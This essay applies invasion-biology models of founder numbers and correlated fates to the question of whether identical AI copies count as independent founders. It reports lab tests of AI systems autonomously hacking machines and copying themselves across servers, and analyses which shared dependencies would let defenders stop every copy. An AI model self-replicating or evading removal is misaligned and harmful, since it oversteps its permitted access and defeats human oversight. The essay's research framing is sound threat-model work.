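# Do identical AI copies count as independent founders?

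## Founders, copies and the two rival answers

Invasion biology is the study of species that people carry, on purpose or by accident, to new places. Most populations that start this way die out, and the number of individuals that arrived is often the best single clue to which ones will last. A similar question now comes up for artificial intelligence. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have copied themselves from one computer to another, and a system that did this outside anyone's control could be hard to remove. If a thousand identical copies were running, it would matter a great deal whether they amounted to a thousand separate chances of a lasting population or something closer to one. Nobody has found a self-sustaining population of AI systems, so the answer has to come from mathematics, analogy with living things, and controlled tests of AI systems.

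### Arrival, establishment and persistence

A propagule is an individual or group of organisms that arrives in a new place and could start a population there, such as a crate of finches or a few seeds in a sack of grain. Ecologists distinguish propagule size, the number of individuals that arrive in one event, from propagule number, the number of events. A hundred finches arriving on one ship are one propagule of size 100, while ten finches arriving on each of ten ships are ten propagules of size 10. The total, which ecologists call propagule pressure, is the same, but the risks differ. One storm can kill everything that came on one ship, but ships arriving in ten different years will not all meet it. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* (Mills 2018) reviews evidence from releases of natural enemies against pests and weeds. Among 74 agents released against weeds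 in Oregon, the number of releases predicted success and their size did not, although some theoretical work suggests the opposite.

A founder is a single arriving individual, or for AI a single running copy, that could start a lasting population by itself. Biologists often use the word more loosely, for every member of the founding group.

Establishment is the founding of a population that sustains itself by reproduction, whether or not it spreads. Persistence is an established population's survival over a stated period, such as ten years. A population can become established without persisting. In the Nicholson–Bailey model, a classic set of equations for a parasitic insect and its host, both populations can become established and one or both still go extinct. AI copies would be established if they made new copies at least as fast as they lost old ones, without anyone keeping them going.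 Whether they then persisted for, say, a year would also depend on what people did about them.

### The formula for separate chances

Suppose that each founder has a chance p of starting a lasting population. It fails with chance 1 − p. If every founder's fate is separate from every other's, the chance that all N of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of establishment, E, is whatever remains:

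E = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.1, one founder gives a 10% chance of establishment, ten give 65%, and fifty give more than 99%. Each extra founder adds less to the chance than the one before.

The formula is mathematically correct, but it applies only if the founders' fates are independent. When ten birds land on an island without fresh water, all ten fail for the same reason, and multiplying their individual chances of failure makes the group look much safer than it is. The more closely the founders' fates are linked, the more the formula overestimates the group's chance of success.

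Ecologists have adjusted the simple formula for other complications. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, a study of ragweed, replaces p with p × N^D, where D lies between 0 and −1, so that each seed's chance falls as more seeds land together. D = 0 leaves the simple formula unchanged. With p = 0.1 and ten seeds, D = −0.5 cuts the group's chance from 65% to about 27%. At D = −1 it stays just under 10% however many seeds arrive, so crowding alone can reduce a large group's chance to roughly that of one founder. *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability*, a study of bacteria that farmers add to soil, raises N to the power c, so ten arrivals may count for more or fewer than ten. Setting c = 1 leaves the simple formula unchanged.

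### How well founder numbers predict establishment

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) ran the largest pooled test, in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*. They selected 56 studies from about 3,000 papers. These studies reported 96 relationships between the scale of an introduction and its success, for plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. The average effect was 0.47 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.59) on a standard scale where 0 means no relationship, which is a solid link but far from a perfect one.

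Eleven of the studies were experiments in which researchers set the number of founders and published usable raw data. In these, every tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (interval 7.0 to 18.5). For example, a group with a 9% chance of establishing would have a little over a 50% chance with ten times as many founders. Most of the increase came between 10 and 100 individuals. By 100, the chance was close to its maximum, though establishment was never certain.

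The simple formula gives a similar result. With p = 0.01, it gives ten founders a 10% chance and a hundred founders a 63% chance, which multiplies the odds by about 16, inside the experimental interval. This is only loose support. In the experiments, the odds rose with the number of founders about as fast as they would if each founder had a separate chance, but Cassey and colleagues did not test whether the founders' fates were separate, and a group whose members partly share their luck could produce a similar curve.

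Not everyone accepts that larger releases succeed more often. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, found no trend among releases of two to ten birds, which succeeded 28% of the time overall. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, answered that such a narrow range of small releases could hardly show one. They re-analysed all 832 introductions in the same data and found a strong effect of founder number. Their reply is convincing on the statistics, but founder number alone accounted for about an eighth of the variation in outcomes. Adding the kind of bird and the place of release brought the total to nearly half. Large groups released in unsuitable places failed anyway. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues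 (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, had already written equations for establishment that allow for differences between places.

Whether any of this carries over to software depends on why larger groups do better. Mills gives several causes. Small groups can die out through bad luck in births and deaths, or in one bad season. They may suffer from Allee effects, in which individuals do worse when few others are around, for instance because they cannot find mates. They also have little genetic variety and may inbreed. Bad luck and bad seasons have obvious counterparts among AI copies. The other causes do not, because a copy needs no mate and a thousand identical copies have no more variety than one.

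Cassey and colleagues found a weaker effect of numbers in plants than in animals, though only 10 of the 96 relationships concerned plants, so the evidence is limited. They suggested that many successful plant invaders are less hindered by small group size because they can reproduce without a partner. If this explanation is right, the analogy implies that a single AI copy is a more plausible founder than a single finch, but that each additional copy adds less than an additional finch would.

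### What copying an AI system involves

The AI systems at issue have two parts, the weights and a program often called a scaffold or harness. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, which total about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The program gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The system needs a machine with enough memory, usually one with graphics processors. To copy itself, it must get access to a second machine, move the weights and the program there, install the software that runs models, start everything and check that the new copy responds.

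A copy is one running instance that can act and make further instances, and copies with the same weights run the same model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) concludes that because a file copy of the weights is perfect, this kind of replication involves no Darwinian evolution.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has measured the steps separately. Its 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 20 families of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining weights, getting money or computing power, deploying onto new machines, and keeping control of those machines. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the formula for separate chances gives about 50% for a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on a single try. Models dealt well with the websites of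 cloud providers and badly with identity checks and with setting up lasting deployments. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast. A model that fails the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to, because the tasks ran in isolated environments and never joined the steps into one chain.

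In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could carry out every step of self-replication. A trial succeeded only if the system started a separate running copy that had all its functions, did not depend on the original to survive, and could replicate in turn. These criteria come close to the definition of a founder. The team gave each of 32 systems ten trials, told it to replicate itself, and supplied the login for a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and one with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

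The team mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. A system that calls a model on a company's server can copy only its outer program. Both the original and the copy stop when the company switches off the server, so they are not separate founders, however far apart they run.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research added a harder first step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). The model had to break into the second machine by itself before setting up a working copy there. The researchers had deliberately left that machine vulnerable.

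| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 (0%) |

Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the top two rows measure skill at installing another model, not self-replication. Refusals also affect the totals, as Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in about 7% of all runs but declined the task in 77 of 124. Success rates still rose steeply over time. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a 6% success rate.

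In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and that one made another in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the run. Each copy held the full weights and needed nothing from the earlier ones.

These were all test environments. The Palisade targets had none of the defences that real companies use, and the prompt specified what to attack and what to copy. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* added that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract notice. Air and colleagues had already argued in their paper that large model transfers are routine wherever people do machine learning. Later experiments also ran on equipment the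 researchers had set up for the purpose. They include an adaptive worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) and a study of cheap household devices, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an AI system sustaining itself by copying outside such tests.

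The success rates give the chance that a system makes one more copy on an undefended machine. They are not values for p, the chance in the formula that one copy's descendants last, because p also depends on how quickly copies are lost, which no one has measured.

### Two arguments about a thousand copies

The first argument, "many founders", goes as follows.

1. Each running copy has everything it needs to start the population again by itself.
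2. Copies end through separate losses. Someone wipes one machine, a hosting bill goes unpaid on another, and neither event makes the end of the remaining copies more likely.
3. When founders' fates are separate, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
4. So N copies count as N founders, and a large enough N makes establishment nearly certain even when p is small.

The second, "one founder", starts from what the copies have in common.

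1. Copies of one system share every trait that matters to their survival, including their weaknesses.
2. A countermeasure, meaning anything people do to stop, remove or disable copies, therefore stops all of them if it stops one.
3. Copies stay the same, so no changed copy turns up on which the countermeasure fails.
4. So the copies succeed or fail together, and the group has about one founder's chance, p, whatever N is.

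For a thousand copies with p = 0.01, the first argument gives a chance of establishment above 99.99% and the second gives 1%. The two estimates differ only in whether they count the copies as a thousand independent founders or as one, so the forecast depends almost entirely on that choice.

The premises have different kinds of support. The Fudan and Palisade tests provide some evidence that a copy can start again by itself, but only for making further copies under easy conditions. The formula is mathematics. The premise that copies are lost separately is an assumption, which looks most natural early on, when most copies end through accidents and neglect and nobody is yet trying to remove them. The claim that copies stay the same follows from how file copying works, as long as no person or copy alters the files or the program around them.

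The argument for "one founder" depends most on its second premise, which combines two claims. The first, that a countermeasure would work on every copy, more or less follows from the copies being alike. The second, that it would stop every copy, also requires the countermeasure to reach every copy, and their being alike does nothing to help with that. Air and colleagues note that an agent that spreads by itself has no single point at which to contain it, so defenders would have to disable every copy.

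## What independence means for a group of founders

The arguments for "many founders" and "one founder" differ on whether the copies' fates are independent. Two founders' fates are independent if learning what happened to one gives no information about the other. Let q = 1 − p be a founder's chance of failing. Two fates are then independent if the chance that both founders fail is the product of their q values. In a larger group, this product rule must hold for every subset of members, not only for pairs.

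Independence requires more than founders not affecting each other. Two birds on opposite shores of an island may never compete for food or infect each other, yet one drought can kill both. Finding one bird dead of thirst is therefore a reason to expect that the other has died the same way.

Suppose half of all years on the island are wet and half are dry. In a wet year each bird has a 50% chance of failing, regardless of what happens to the others. In a dry year every bird fails. Someone who knows the year is wet can treat the birds as independent, so the chance that two of them both fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The birds are not independent for someone who doesn't know which kind of year it is. Over all years a single bird fails 75% of the time, so multiplying the birds' individual chances gives 56% for two birds, but the true figure is the average of 25% and 100%, or 62.5%. For ten birds,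 multiplying gives about 6%, while the true figure is just over 50%.

Statisticians call such fates conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once the circumstances are known. While the circumstances are unknown, the correlation between these birds' fates is one third, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Whether founders are independent therefore depends partly on what the person making the estimate already knows.

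"Circumstances" can mean anything unknown to the forecaster that affects all the founders, such as the weather. This includes facts settled before anyone arrives, such as whether the founders share an inherited weakness that lets the same countermeasure work on all of them. For AI copies, the unknowns might include how quickly hosting companies act on complaints or whether defenders can reliably detect the model.

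### Why shared circumstances make total failure likelier

Suppose N founders are alike and, in any given set of circumstances, each fails with chance q independently of the others. They then all fail with chance q^N in those circumstances. The overall chance that all fail is the average of q^N over the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each is. The simple formula treats the founders as fully independent, so it averages q first and then raises that average to the power N. The result is never larger than the average of q^N, so the simple formula never understates the chance that at least one founder succeeds.

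With two founders, this is because the average of q² minus the square of the average q is the variance of q, a measure of spread that cannot be negative. In the island example, the variance is 0.0625, the gap between 62.5% and 56.25%.

For larger groups, let m be the average q. The graph of q^N curves upward, so it never drops below the straight line that touches it at m:

q^N ≥ m^N + N × m^(N−1) × (q − m)

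Averaging both sides over the circumstances removes the last term, because m is the average of q. The average of q^N is therefore at least m^N. For two or more founders, the two are equal only if q is the same in all circumstances.

The group's chance of failing also has an upper limit. Since q is at most 1, q^N is never larger than q, so a group is never more likely to fail than a single member. The two limits correspond to the rival answers about a thousand copies. The "one founder" figure is exactly right only if every possible set of circumstances guarantees either that every founder fails or that every founder succeeds. Copies could have a great deal in common without meeting that condition.

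The inequality assumes that founders respond to circumstances in the same way. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and one bird has a 50% chance of success in wet years and none in dry years, while a bird of a different kind has the reverse. Only one of them can succeed in any given year, so both fail 50% of the time, compared with 56% if their outcomes were independent. Identical founders in identical conditions cannot have a lower chance of all failing than independent founders would, unless they affect each other directly.

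### A loss that ends every founder

The "many founders" argument assumes that all losses are separate. A shared loss is the end of many founders from one cause. The simplest model that contains both has a shared loss that ends everyone with chance c. If it does not happen, each founder succeeds separately with chance p:

E = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

If a shared loss ends every founder 30% of the time (c = 0.3), and each founder otherwise has an independent 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), one founder succeeds 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% of the time. These values are illustrative, and the results are calculated from them, not measured in any species or AI system. If founders were fully independent, each with a 3.5% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 30% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 97% of the time. With the shared loss, those figures are 28% and 70%. No number of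 founders, even a thousand, can raise the chance above 70%, because the shared loss ends them all the other 30% of the time.

The error from assuming independence is tiny for ten founders but large for a hundred. An observer would need to see more than two thousand introductions of ten founders each to clearly distinguish the gap between 28% and 30% from chance. The independent formula could therefore fit a record of small introductions very well and still give a badly wrong forecast for a large one.

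The correlation between two founders in this model is also tiny, about 0.016, but it limits the whole group's chance of producing a success. Both founders succeed 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.175% of the time, against 0.1225% if they were independent.

At least one experiment on a living invader points to a ceiling of this kind. Gertzen, Leung and Yan (2011), in *Propagule pressure, Allee effects and the probability of establishment*, put between 1 and 32 spiny water fleas into each of 19 plastic enclosures in an Ontario lake. They counted the overwintering eggs and hatched them in the laboratory. No new generation appeared in 11 of the enclosures. They then built a population model from these results and field data. In the model, a single flea introduced before mid-August had about a 15% chance of founding a population, and the chance levelled off at 75–80% above 20 fleas. A shared loss would produce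 a ceiling below 100%, but the shape of the curve alone does not identify the cause.

Gertzen and colleagues also checked whether the animals' luck was shared. Growth per head becomes steadier as a group gets larger if individuals vary separately, because good and bad luck average out, but not if they vary together. While the fleas were reproducing asexually, growth per head did become steadier with more founders. When they switched to sexual reproduction and laid winter eggs, the number of eggs per head became more variable as the population grew, which suggested that their luck was shared.

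The enclosures did not differ in temperature, oxygen or the other conditions the researchers measured, so the surroundings were an unlikely cause. The team suggested that the fleas in each enclosure were close relatives, descended asexually from a few founders, and so shared traits that affected egg-laying. If so, founders can succeed or fail together because of what they inherited, even when their surroundings are the same as those of other groups. The evidence is thin, as the team acknowledged, because the result depended on a few data points and the team proposed the explanation only after seeing it.

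### Chances that vary between introductions

A shared loss is all-or-nothing, but more often one place or time is only somewhat better than another. Duncan and colleagues allowed for this by letting p vary between introductions, with every founder in the same introduction having the same p. They described the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its average is a / (a + b).

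The correlation between the fates of two founders in one introduction is 1 / (a + b + 1). Their fates are correlated only because both depend on p, so their covariance is the variance of p. Dividing that by the variance of a single founder's fate gives the correlation.

If p averages 0.05 and the correlation is 0.2, a is 0.2 and b is 3.8. Half of all introductions then have a p below about 0.6%, and about one in thirteen has a p above 20%. These values are also only illustrative.

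With these values, the chance that all N founders fail is the product of N fractions, starting 3.8/4 × 4.8/5 × 5.8/6 and adding 1 to the top and bottom each time. Each fraction is the chance that the next founder fails if all the earlier ones have failed. The first founder has a 5% chance of success. After ten failures the next founder has a 1.4% chance, and after a hundred, less than 0.2%. The chance falls because the earlier failures are evidence that this is one of the poor introductions, not because the later founders themselves have changed.

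With ten such founders, at least one succeeds about 24% of the time, compared with 40% if they were independent and each had a 5% chance. With a hundred, the figure is about 49% instead of 99%, and with a thousand it is about 68%. The chance keeps rising toward 100% as founders are added, because p is never exactly zero, but it rises extremely slowly. Reaching a 99% chance takes 90 independent founders, or about 34 billion founders who share their luck to this degree.

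So it matters whether some circumstances are hopeless or merely bad. In a computer simulation of cane toads, larger numbers overcame bad luck. Pili, Schumaker and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape Heterogeneity and Environmental Dynamics Improve Predictions of Establishment Success*, found that groups of 20 or more simulated toads established at least 90% of the time, whatever the layout of the land or the season of arrival. For groups of five or fewer, arriving just before the breeding season in a landscape with clustered habitats raised the success rate by up to 18%. The simulated land was broadly suitable for toads, however, and Pili and colleagues treat a suitable environment as a condition that has to hold before numbers can help.

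#### Evidence from released insects

The pattern appears in controlled releases of a psyllid, a small sap-sucking insect used against a weed. *Data and R code to produce Figure 2*, an appendix to the 2014 paper by Duncan and colleagues, lists the 55 releases and whether each population was still present five years later. If every psyllid had the same independent chance, p, the value that best fits all the releases would be about 3.7%. The table compares this single value with a beta distribution with a = 0.6 and b = 6, found by trial and error, which implies an average p of 9% and a correlation of 0.13.

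| Planned release | Average number released | Populations established | Simple formula, p = 3.7% | Varying p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 of 10 | 7% | 16% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3 of 10 | 13% | 26% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 4 of 10 | 28% | 42% |
| 30 | 25.7 | 6 of 10 | 62% | 64% |
| 90 | 79.2 | 8 of 10 | 95% | 80% |
| 270 | 205.2 | 5 of 5 | over 99% | 88% |

The simple formula underestimates the success of small releases and overestimates that of releases of around 80 insects. Duncan and colleagues expected this bend in the curve in most data sets, and took it as a sign that introductions often fail because the place is unfavourable rather than because the founders are few. The psyllid record offers only modest support, with ten releases or fewer at each size. Crowding could also bend the curve this way.

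Dung beetles provide a larger test. Australia's national science agency released them across the continent between 1969 and 1984 to clear cattle dung. Duncan (2016) analysed 391 releases of two species in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*.

Of 293 releases of the beetle *Onthophagus gazella*, 223 succeeded, and the number of beetles released, which ranged from 53 to 7,380, had little effect. The simple formula fitted worse than a model that gave every release the same chance of success. Temperature explained most of the difference in outcomes. All 37 releases failed at sites where the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15 °C, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25 °C. Beetles at the same site nearly always succeeded or failed together, which fits the "one founder" argument, because the climate determined the outcome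 for all of them.

For *Onitis alexis*, by contrast, 46 of 98 releases succeeded, larger ones more often, and the simple formula fitted about as well as the formula with varying p. Each beetle had about a 0.19% chance of founding a population at a typical site. If those chances were independent, 60 beetles would succeed 11% of the time and 2,000 beetles 98% of the time. The results are consistent with roughly independent founders, though neither formula was good at predicting which releases would succeed.

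Duncan then added climate to the formulas to test conditional independence directly. For *Onitis alexis*, allowing further variation in p did not improve the fit once the model included rainfall. For *Onthophagus gazella*, it still improved the fit considerably after the model included temperature. Large groups at sites with intermediate temperatures failed more often than independent chances would predict, so these beetles evidently shared something that the temperature records did not capture. Founders can therefore look independent or strongly linked depending on which of their circumstances the model includes.

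No comparable record exists for AI copies, so nobody can estimate a and b for them. A forecaster can still use the same formula for a p that is fixed but unknown, with the beta distribution expressing uncertainty about its value. The arithmetic is the same for a single introduction but not for several. Suppose ten introductions of a hundred founders each, with a = 0.2 and b = 3.8. If each introduction has its own separate p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If all ten have the same unknown p, the chance is 68%, the same as for one introduction of a thousand founders. The ten would have the same p if it depended on the founders themselves rather than on the circumstances of each introduction.

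### How many independent founders a group is worth

It would be convenient to replace a correlated group with a smaller number of independent founders. Survey statisticians have a standard way to do this. Interviewing twenty people in one village tells a pollster less than interviewing twenty people scattered across a country, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. If the correlation between any two answers is rho, the effective sample size is

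N / (1 + (N − 1) × rho)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The variance of the sum of N answers includes N variances and a covariance for each of the N × (N − 1) ordered pairs. When rho is above 0, the covariances multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (N − 1) × rho, as if the sample had shrunk by that factor. With rho = 0.2, a hundred answers are worth 4.8 independent ones and a thousand are worth 4.98, and the effective sample size stays below 5 however many people the pollster interviews.

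This cap would be misleading for founders because it applies to estimates of an average, whereas extinction depends on whether every founder fails. Suppose p is 1% in a particular introduction. About 1% of founders succeed on average whether ten or a thousand arrive, so the extra founders add almost nothing to an estimate of the 5% average across all introductions. But ten founders have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a thousand are practically certain of one.

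The relevant measure for extinction is the equivalent number of founders, which is the number of independent founders that would have the same chance of all failing as the actual group. It equals the logarithm of the chance that all fail divided by the logarithm of one founder's average chance of failing. The table gives the results for the two illustrative models.

| | 10 founders | 100 founders | 1,000 founders |
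|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared loss (c = 0.3, p = 0.05)** | | | |
| Chance of establishment | 28% | 70% | 70% |
| Equivalent number of founders | 9.3 | 33 | 34 |
| Effective sample size | 8.8 | 39 | 60 |
| **Varying p (average 0.05, correlation 0.2)** | | | |
| Chance of establishment | 24% | 49% | 68% |
| Equivalent number of founders | 5.3 | 13 | 22 |
| Effective sample size | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

In the model with varying p, the survey formula gives less than half the true number of equivalent independent founders for a group of a hundred. Five independent founders would succeed only 23% of the time. Beyond a hundred, each tenfold increase in group size adds about nine equivalent founders, with no upper limit. In the shared-loss model, the formula overestimates the number for a thousand founders, giving 60 instead of 34. By the same reasoning, if one water flea has a 15% chance of success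 and the ceiling is 75–80%, no group of fleas, however large, would be equivalent to more than about eight to ten independent founders.

No formula that uses only the correlation between pairs can fix this. In the shared-loss model with c = 0.79 and p = 0.24, one founder succeeds 5% of the time and the correlation between two founders is 0.2, both the same as in the model with varying p. But the chance that at least one of a hundred founders succeeds is only 21%, instead of 49%. That chance depends on how often circumstances are so bad that everyone fails, which the correlation between pairs doesn't measure.

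### Reading the shape of the curve

Ecologists often cannot observe shared circumstances directly, so they look at how the chance of establishment rises with numbers. The US National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter on organisms in ships' ballast water, sets out the usual method. It first rewrites the simple formula as E = 1 − e^(−αN), where α is minus the natural logarithm of 1 − p. This changes nothing, but it makes room for the kind of exponent on N that the study of soil bacteria used, here called k:

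E = 1 − e^(−αN^k)

If k is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, because individuals do better in company.

Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, fitted this kind of curve to the spread of zebra mussels among 1,589 lakes in Michigan. They estimated the number of arriving mussels from boat traffic and used records of which lakes had mussels between 1992 and 1996. The data favoured an S-shape. They then tested the forecasts on invasions from 1997 to 2001. Under the S-shaped model, the average predicted risk was four times as high for lakes that were later invaded as for lakes that were not. Under the model in which each mussel has a separate chance of founding a population, it was twice as high. The best forecasts found up to nine times as many invasions as random guessing would have.

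If N founders count as N^k independent ones, an exponent k below 1 means that each extra founder adds less than an independent founder would, as happens when founders share their circumstances. The psyllid releases give a k of roughly 0.5. With k = 0.5, a hundred founders count as ten independent ones and a thousand as about 32.

The exponent k rises when founders help one another and falls when they share the same luck, so a species affected by both could have k close to 1 and appear to have independent founders. Duncan notes that the combined formulas can detect founders' effect on one another only where the environment does not vary strongly. A good fit to the simple formula is therefore weak evidence of independence.

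### Arriving together or at different times

Biologists derive p from a branching process, a model in which each individual leaves a random number of descendants and the line either dies out or keeps growing. Suppose that in every generation an individual either dies, with chance 0.45, or leaves two descendants, with chance 0.55. Its line ends if it dies or if the lines of both descendants end. The chance q that a line ends is therefore given by q = 0.45 + 0.55 × q², so q = 0.818 and p = 1 − q = 0.182. If ten individuals start separate lines, all the lines end with chance 0.818^10, or about 13%.

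The multiplication is valid only if the founders' deaths are independent. Suppose that good and bad generations are equally likely, with a 20% chance of death in good ones and 70% in bad ones. The average chance of death is still 45%. But the chance that all ten founders die in the first generation rises from 0.03% to 1.4%, about forty times as high, because a bad generation raises the risk for all ten at once.

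In 1996, Haccou and Iwasa used branching processes to work out how random environmental fluctuations affect invasions. Haccou explains in *Implications of environmental fluctuations for establishment probability* that a new line is most likely to die out in its first few generations, so its fate depends heavily on conditions when it arrives. Founders that arrive one after another therefore have a better chance of establishing themselves than the same number arriving together.

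Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all seasons are good and half are bad, and that each founder has a 10% chance of success in a good season and none in a bad one. If twenty founders arrive in one season, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%. The chance rises to 55% if ten arrive in each of two unrelated seasons, and to 64% if one arrives in each of twenty. In that last case no two founders share a season, so their chance is the same as for twenty fully independent founders. The review article *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* likewise distinguishes larger groups, which mainly protect against the bad luck of individuals, from more separate arrivals, which mainly protect against bad conditions.

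Spreading arrivals over time helps only if conditions change between them. Haccou and Serra (2021), in *Establishment versus population growth in spatio-temporally varying environments*, describe earlier models in which a limited series of arrivals was less likely to succeed when consecutive seasons were more alike. If a bad spell lasts long enough, it affects every arrival, so spreading them over twenty dates is little better than having them all arrive on one.

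Their own model adds a second location, which can reverse the result. They simulated repeated arrivals of a crop gene in a wild plant population that lived in two places, each with better and worse generations. Long spells of similar conditions still reduced the chance of establishment when both places had good and bad times together, or when plants moved often between them, but increased it when the two places varied separately or in opposite directions. Under this model, founders in two places are better protected if the places have bad periods at different times, which distance alone does not ensure.

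## What identical copies share and where they differ

The "one founder" argument begins with the premise that copies of one AI system share every trait that matters to their survival. Botanists have long argued over a similar premise, because many plants also multiply by copying themselves.

### One clone or many plants

Strawberry plants send out runners that take root and grow into new plants. Aspens send up new trunks from their roots, so a stand of hundreds or thousands of trees can be a single clone. Botanists call everything that grew from one fertilised egg a genet, and each separate plant or trunk within it a ramet.

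Dandelions can set seed without fertilisation, so many separate plants may carry nearly the same genes. In *What are dandelions and aphids?* (1977), the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that a whole clone of this kind is one individual in evolutionary terms. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) quotes his description of such a clone as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

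The argument for counting a clone as one individual compares plants that differ by small steps. An oak is one individual, although its branches grow and flower separately. An aspen clone differs mainly in that its connections are underground. Violets differ from aspens in that their runners are thin and break easily. Dandelions have no runners, and their seeds do the same job. No single step looks large enough to turn one individual into many.

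The main objection to counting only genets is that ramets live and die separately. Clarke (2012), in *Plant individuality*, sets out the case for counting ramets. A ramet matures and ages on its own schedule, while a genet has no clear stages of life. Counting only genets also gives odd results. The water weed hydrilla has only female plants in Florida and cannot set seed there. A count of new genets therefore gives it no reproductive success, yet it chokes waterways throughout the state. Godfrey-Smith adds that if every new individual had to be genetically new, a bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced.

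Both sides accept that a genet survives as long as one of its ramets does, which is the fact that matters most for establishment. Clarke describes a suggestion that some plants clone themselves for this reason, since a single event is unlikely to kill all the scattered parts. Even if Janzen is right that a clone is one individual, it could still have many chances to survive. Likewise, calling a thousand AI copies "one individual" would not show that they have only one founder's chance of establishing.

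The plants also show that being alike is different from being connected. Aspen trunks on one root system are as genetically alike as violets whose runners have broken. But whatever kills the aspens' roots could kill every trunk, while the violets no longer have a common part to lose. AI copies can likewise be alike, connected, or both.

### The layers of an AI copy

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a member of an AI population as an active system with a particular model, set of tools, resource budget and way of recording its memory. A new system counts as a member only once it can help add more members, so copying a weights file or renting a machine is not enough. A main agent and its helpers count as one member if they act as one system.

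They describe three ways such a population could add members. Agents could steal the keys that give access to a company's model, install downloadable weights on hijacked machines, or steal their own weights. What the copies share depends on the route, so it helps to examine them layer by layer.

| Layer | What copies may have in common | How one cause could end them all |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Skills, habits and blind spots | Someone finds an input that disables the model and gets it to every copy |
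| Instructions and memory | Plans, passwords, lists of other copies | Defenders seize one copy's files and use them to find the rest |
| Tools | The program around the model, and other software | One flaw opens every copy to the same attack |
| Machine | Hardware, power supply, owner | The owner wipes the machine |
| Network | Hosting company, internet provider, message channel | The company cuts off its customers' machines |
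| Account or model provider | Login, source of money, rented model | The company closes the account or stops serving the model |

The table is reasoning from how these systems work. Nobody has measured how often each kind of loss would happen.

Sharing weights makes copies alike but doesn't connect them, so a countermeasure still has to reach each one. If copies depend on the same machine, network or account, one action there stops them all, even if the person taking it doesn't know how many copies exist. Shared tools may or may not connect copies. A flaw in a program that each copy installed separately is only a common weakness, but if all the copies take automatic updates from one source, whoever controls that source can reach them all.

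A model of population growth can easily obscure this difference. In Crawley and Tanaka's simplest equation, a population grows when the additions per member in each interval exceed the fraction of members lost. Their causes of loss include exhausted budgets, expired credentials and discovery by defenders. The equation tracks the expected number of copies, so it gives the same result whether those losses are separate or shared.

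Suppose a population of a hundred copies loses an average of 10% and adds 15% in each interval. If each copy independently has a 10% risk of ending, the population almost certainly survives and grows. If instead all the copies share a 10% risk of ending at once in each interval, the expected number still rises, but the chance that any copy remains after 20 intervals is only 12%.

### Agents that copy their instructions and rent their model

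The "one founder" argument assumes that copies have the same weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from early 2026, describes agents that could spread without copying any weights. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent able to work on its own for long periods. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that hold each agent's instructions and character. The model usually runs on a company's servers.

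Such an agent could copy itself by renting a server, installing OpenClaw, sending its text files there and starting the program. The weights of a model with 500 billion learned numbers would take up about a terabyte, at least a million times as much as the text files. UK AISI's *RepliBench* also covered agents of this kind.

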